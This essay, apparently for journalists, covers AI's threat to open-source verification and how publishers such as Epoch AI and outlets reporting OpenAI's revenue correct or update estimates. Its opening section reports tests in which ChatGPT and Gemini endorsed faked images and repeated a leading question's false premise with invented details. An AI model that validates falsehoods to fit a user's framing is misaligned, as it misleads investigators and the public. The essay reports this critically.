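A convincing image may now show something that never happened. Staff of WITNESS, an organization that helps people document abuses on video, wrote the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. OSINT means open-source intelligence.

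In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video that appeared to show an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Investigators matched the buildings to the real street, and other footage confirmed that strikes had occurred there, so some declared the video genuine. But specialists in detecting AI-generated material found blurred patches and movements that looked physically wrong. The dispute remains unresolved.

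Matching a video to a location shows that the event could have happened there, but it doesn't show that the video is real. Even if a picture of server racks in a data center shows the right hills through an open door, the hills may come from a real photo and the racks from an image generator. To count the racks, an analyst would need the original file, a witness or a second image from an independent source.

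Chatbots can make such fakes more persuasive. WITNESS staff gave ChatGPT an AI-generated video labeled "CCTV – Gaza Border", and it suggested two real border crossings as the location without flagging the video as artificial. They also altered a photo of a shopping center in Iraq to make the building seem intact in October 2025, although a fire had destroyed it in July. Gemini's output described the shadows as consistent with the false time stamp. It mentioned the fire only after the staff asked whether the building still looked like that.

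The wording of a question also changed the answer. Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. When the question suggested that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini's answer repeated the error and added invented details. A chatbot asked to "confirm" a location may therefore just repeat the analyst's guess.

These were demonstrations with a few images, and the models date from 2025. Some answers improved when the staff repeated the tests later, so newer models may do better. But this also means that a reader who repeats an analyst's question next month may get a different answer. The WITNESS staff recommend that investigators document every step, involve people who know the place, and learn how AI models fail. The advice is sensible, but they don't report testing whether it catches more fakes.

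These four cases do not show how often open-source claims are wrong. They are famous because they failed or caused a long dispute, and nobody knows how many ordinary claims were made for each of them. Some false claims also never become famous, because nobody checks them. To estimate an error rate, a researcher would have to choose the claims before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every chip estimate that a publisher released in one year. The researcher would also have to report uncheckable claims separately, because counting them as correct would reward the vaguest publishers.

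## How publishers correct estimates and how readers respond

A published estimate can change because it was wrong, because new evidence came out, or because the publisher started counting something else. Suppose a publisher lowers its estimate of Brume's fleet from 100,000 chips to 80,000. If it had counted one building twice, the change is a correction, because the first estimate was wrong on the evidence then available. If Brume has just disclosed that it has 80,000 chips, the change is an update. If the publisher has decided to leave out chips in storage, it has changed the definition, and both numbers may be right.

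A correction gives readers a reason to doubt the publisher's checking. Updates are a reason for doubt only if the new values fall outside the publisher's 90% intervals more than about one time in ten. A change of definition makes the old and new figures hard to compare, but it isn't an error.

### Epoch AI's revisions in 2026

Epoch AI keeps dated records of changes to its datasets. The table combines the *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales with the *Changelog* (2026) for chip owners.

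| Date | Change | What prompted it | Was the new value in the earlier range? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Computing power of Google's TPUs raised by 36% | Feedback from unnamed experts | Probably | Update |
| January 29 | Nvidia prices in the code were higher than intended | Epoch AI found the bug | Yes, the total barely moved | Correction |
| March 23 | Trainium2 cut from about 2.5 to 1.4 million chips | Amazon disclosed a number | No | Update |
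| April 15 | About 1 million H100e removed from the total for all owners | Not stated | Probably, since the total fell by only 5% | Correction |
| April 30 | Smuggled Nvidia chips added for China | Epoch AI's decision | Doesn't apply | Change of definition |

The clearest miss was Epoch AI's early January estimate of 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5 Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch AI recorded the change almost seven weeks later. Epoch AI notes that "landed" could mean delivered or operational, that Amazon said "over 1.4M" on its earnings call, and that the number seems to describe early February, not the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests an error margin of about 10% for Amazon's figure.

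Most of the error came from the guess that two campuses held about half of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI has since lowered its count for the campuses from 1.3 million to about 1.03 million. If the new count is right, the original was too high by a factor of 1.26. The campuses also held about 74% of Amazon's chips rather than the assumed 52%, which made the estimate too high by another factor of 1.42. Multiplied together, the two errors account for the whole overestimate, a factor of 1.8.

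The range was also too narrow for the evidence available in January. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is least confident in its Trainium estimates and that the top of most of its intervals is roughly twice the bottom, but for Trainium2 the top was only 1.5 times the bottom. Morgan Stanley had forecast that Amazon's supplier would make 1.1 to 1.4 million of the chips in 2025, but You and colleagues thought this "now looks like an underestimate". Even an interval of the usual width around 2.5 million would have missed, because it would have started at about 1.7 million.

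Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology that its first estimate was about 1.8 times too high, and it still describes the old approach there. The methodology also includes a rebuilt version of the old method, which gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. That interval contains Amazon's number, but Epoch AI chose the inputs after Amazon had announced it, so this doesn't count as a successful test.

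The 36% increase for Google's TPUs is harder to judge, because Google doesn't disclose how many it has. Epoch AI had assumed that Google moved to new TPU generations more slowly than the experts believed. The new assumptions raised the estimated number of chips by only 5%, but raised the estimated computing power of the average chip by about 29%. Epoch AI doesn't say who the experts were or how they knew, so a source descriptor would have been useful.

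Epoch AI's intervals typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the old TPU interval probably contained the new value. The new interval, however, may not contain the old value. Epoch AI's April estimate was almost 4 million H100e, and undoing the 36% increase gives about 2.9 million, which is below the April interval's lower end of 3.1 million. If the April interval excludes Epoch AI's own best guess from January, it is probably too narrow.

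The two revisions largely canceled out in the world total. Removing 1.1 million Trainium2s subtracted about 720,000 H100e, while the TPU revision added roughly a million. In July, The Decoder's story about the total of more than 15 million H100e from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* still had no note about the revisions. The headline didn't need one, but anyone who had used the database to compare Amazon with Google had relied on wrong figures for both companies.

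The Nvidia bug made chip prices too high in Epoch AI's code, so the model underestimated the number of chips. After Epoch AI fixed the bug, its estimate of H100s and H200s exceeded the figure Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its original value. It didn't publish the total between the two steps, so the changelog doesn't show how far the corrected estimate exceeded the disclosed figure.

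It was reasonable to use Nvidia's disclosure to help set the model's prices, since it is better evidence than press reports of chip prices. But the same disclosure can't also serve as an independent check on the model. Epoch AI still describes its Nvidia estimates as "corroborated" by the company's disclosures for the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which is now partly circular for Hopper. Blackwell is a fairer test, and the model's estimate was less accurate there, at 2.54 million chips against about 3 million disclosed.

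The addition of smuggled chips on April 30 could also mislead someone comparing the figures from early April and May into thinking that China had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips in a month. Including Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute from just over 5% to between 8 and 9%.

### Old figures that stayed in circulation

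Epoch AI's ownership data assigns each chip to a named owner or to "Other". Until April 15, Epoch AI failed to subtract all of Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so it counted about 1 million H100e twice. It hasn't said how it noticed the error. Comparing the ownership data with the sales data would have revealed it, and the correction brought the two totals into line.

The extra million H100e also affected Epoch AI's main finding, the share of the world's compute held by five hyperscalers. If they own 71% of 20 million H100e, they have 14.2 million, which is 68% of 21 million. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the five companies controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. A later Epoch AI page gives 71%, up from 63%.

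In June, the newsletter still had the old figure. Epoch AI's launch announcement, dated April 6, now has "over 70%" and no visible note of a change. But Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), published on April 10, attributed "more than 60%" to Epoch AI. The institute probably edited the announcement after finding the error. If so, anyone who quoted the original accurately would now appear to have misquoted it.

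A repost of the Network World article still has "more than 60%", which is true of 71%. The article also wrongly describes Amazon's compute as split about equally between AMD's chips and Trainium, a mistake that Epoch AI's correction wouldn't fix. Epoch AI attributes most of Amazon's compute to Nvidia.

### OpenAI's $70 billion in revenue

In September 2026, Axios, Reuters and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. Annualized revenue is often one month's sales multiplied by 12. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that the September figure was almost $50 billion.

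Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the gap to a difference in how revenue is defined. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The choice of method doesn't affect profit, because the cloud company keeps the same amount either way.

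The published explanations don't fully account for the $20 billion gap. The Reuters story *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI's total revenue. Either OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share, or OpenAI leaves out some partner sales altogether, as Reuters says it does.

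Anthropic could look bigger or smaller than OpenAI depending on which explanation is right. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July, and partner sales had made up about half of its revenue the year before. If that share still held, subtracting the partners' cut would leave about $60 billion, more than OpenAI's $50 billion in September. Excluding partner sales entirely would leave about $33 billion, less than OpenAI's figure.

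Axios and Reuters acknowledged in October that they had reported the higher figure, but they presented the change as news about OpenAI, not as a correction. By contrast, the *New York Times*'s editors' note on the al-Ahli explosion criticized the newspaper's own coverage. The two outlets' choice is defensible because, according to Reuters, OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors, so the September stories may have been accurate about what the company said. However, those stories all relied on OpenAI's claim, and Axios did not explain the accounting behind it until October.

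The new wording could also mislead someone reading quickly into thinking that sales had fallen, because Reuters called the $50 billion "a drop from what it signaled earlier". Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI stocks fell on the news. Investors may have had good reason to sell if they had just learned how much OpenAI's partners keep. A clearer headline would have included both figures and what each one counts.

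### Written correction policies

Fact-checkers have rules for telling readers about such changes. Lead Stories' *Corrections Policy* sorts them into three categories. The site makes a correction if an article contained wrong information and the right information was available at the time, or if an arithmetic mistake affected the conclusion. It adds a dated note to the article and lists the correction on a public page. An update adds supporting facts or covers later events, such as the actual death of a celebrity years after a death hoax. The site fixes spelling and style without telling readers if the meaning doesn't change.

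Under these rules, Epoch AI's launch announcement would need a dated note about the Oracle error. Trainium2 is a harder case because Amazon knew the right number in January but the public didn't. Lead Stories also issues a correction whenever new information changes an article's conclusion, so it would probably issue one for Trainium2. That rule suits a fact-checker, whose conclusions are usually "true" or "false". A publisher of estimates also needs a way to say that a guess was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

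Investigators who follow the Berkeley Protocol save and hash their evidence, so a later reader can see what they based a conclusion on. But people who read the first version won't learn from the saved evidence that the conclusion has changed. Directive 203 comes closer to solving this, since it requires intelligence analysts to explain how a new judgment differs from earlier ones.

Revisions by paid analysts are the hardest for the public to follow. SemiAnalysis describes its data center model as proprietary, so only a subscriber who keeps old copies can see which entries for buildings or tenants have changed.

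### How readers respond to corrections

Corrections can make readers better informed but less trusting. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) used simulated Twitter feeds to compare the effects of a news outlet's own retraction, a third party's message questioning the story, and both together. The study had 2,862 participants, according to a summary of the same title by the researchers' partner organization, News Co/Lab (2023). The outlet's own retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about the story more than the third party's message did, but it also reduced their trust in the outlet.

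Some loss of trust after a correction is reasonable, because the error is evidence about the outlet's reliability. But readers may then favor outlets that don't correct their errors. Suppose two newsletters each make ten errors a year, and one corrects nine while the other corrects one. A reader who judges them by the number of corrections will trust the second more, even though it leaves more errors uncorrected.

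Trust can also fall when journalists correct someone else's false claim. Bachmann and Valenzuela (2023), in *Studying the Downstream Effects of Fact-Checking on Social Media*, ran two experiments in Chile with a total of 1,472 participants. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by similar amounts whatever their format. But people who saw political fact-checks trusted the news less and thought the media more biased than control groups did, especially when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited their own views. A publisher that debunks someone else's inflated estimate of China's chips may therefore lose trust among readers who wanted to believe the estimate.

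Retractions also leave some of the original belief in place. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) tested this with a variation on a standard laboratory task in which people draw conclusions from colored balls taken from a container. The researchers sometimes retracted a piece of evidence by revealing that it had been uninformative. People changed their beliefs about one-third less in response to a retraction than to new evidence that should have had the same effect. If an article raises a reader's belief in a claim from 50% to 80%, a full retraction should bring it back to 50%, but a response one-third weaker would leave it at about 60%.

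Participants had no political stake in colored balls, so loyalty to a side can't explain the result. The researchers attribute it partly to complexity, because a retraction is information about other information and is harder to process than a direct fact. In a later version of the paper, Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) report that the results held across different groups of participants and variations in the design.

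This suggests that publishers should put the new evidence first. "Amazon says it has 1.4 million Trainium2 chips" should change more minds than "our estimate of 2.5 million was wrong", though an honest correction needs both. However, none of these experiments used numerical estimates with intervals. Readers who were told "2.5 million, but possibly 1.3 million" may be less surprised by a revision, and lose less trust, than readers of a retracted news story.

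### What publishers gain and lose

Corrections give readers more accurate information, but the publisher bears most of the loss of trust. In an article on the retraction study, Nieman Lab quotes the view that a short-term loss of credibility is "a risk they should be willing to take". That is a good ethical argument, but it gives a publisher with paying customers little financial reason to admit mistakes.

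A publisher has more reason to admit an error if someone else might find it. Suppose that a publisher loses one unit of trust by admitting an error and five by getting caught hiding it. Hiding the error then loses less trust on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. The real losses are unknown, but the example suggests that free data and public code encourage publishers to report errors first, because outsiders can find them more easily. Charging for access makes errors harder for outsiders to find and weakens that incentive, although subscribers who lose money because of a bad estimate can cancel.

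Epoch AI's admission about Oracle is better evidence of good faith than its admission about Trainium2. Amazon had announced its Trainium2 number to investors, so Epoch AI could hardly have kept its old estimate. Few outsiders would have added up two datasets to find the Oracle error. But a reader who saw only the edited announcement would not know that Epoch AI had corrected anything.

A company can also force publishers to revise an estimate about it, but it chooses when to speak and how much to reveal. Amazon gave a specific number of chips, but Anthropic said only that most outside estimates of its training compute were too high. Because it didn't identify which ones, publishers had little guidance on which entries to change.

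A publisher can also make future updates easier by giving a range that reflects its uncertainty from the start. If Epoch AI had put Trainium2 at 1.2 to 3 million chips, Amazon's disclosure would have narrowed the estimate instead of contradicting it. But fear of public corrections could push a publisher toward ranges too wide to be useful.

News outlets that repeated the old figure have even less reason to correct it. They didn't make the original mistake, may never hear about the correction, and gain little by editing an article from months ago. Epoch AI invites readers to report errors in its data, but its changelogs reach only people who look for them. When Lead Stories changes a headline, it also enters the page into Twitter's and Facebook's link-preview tools so that the new headline appears wherever people have already shared the article.
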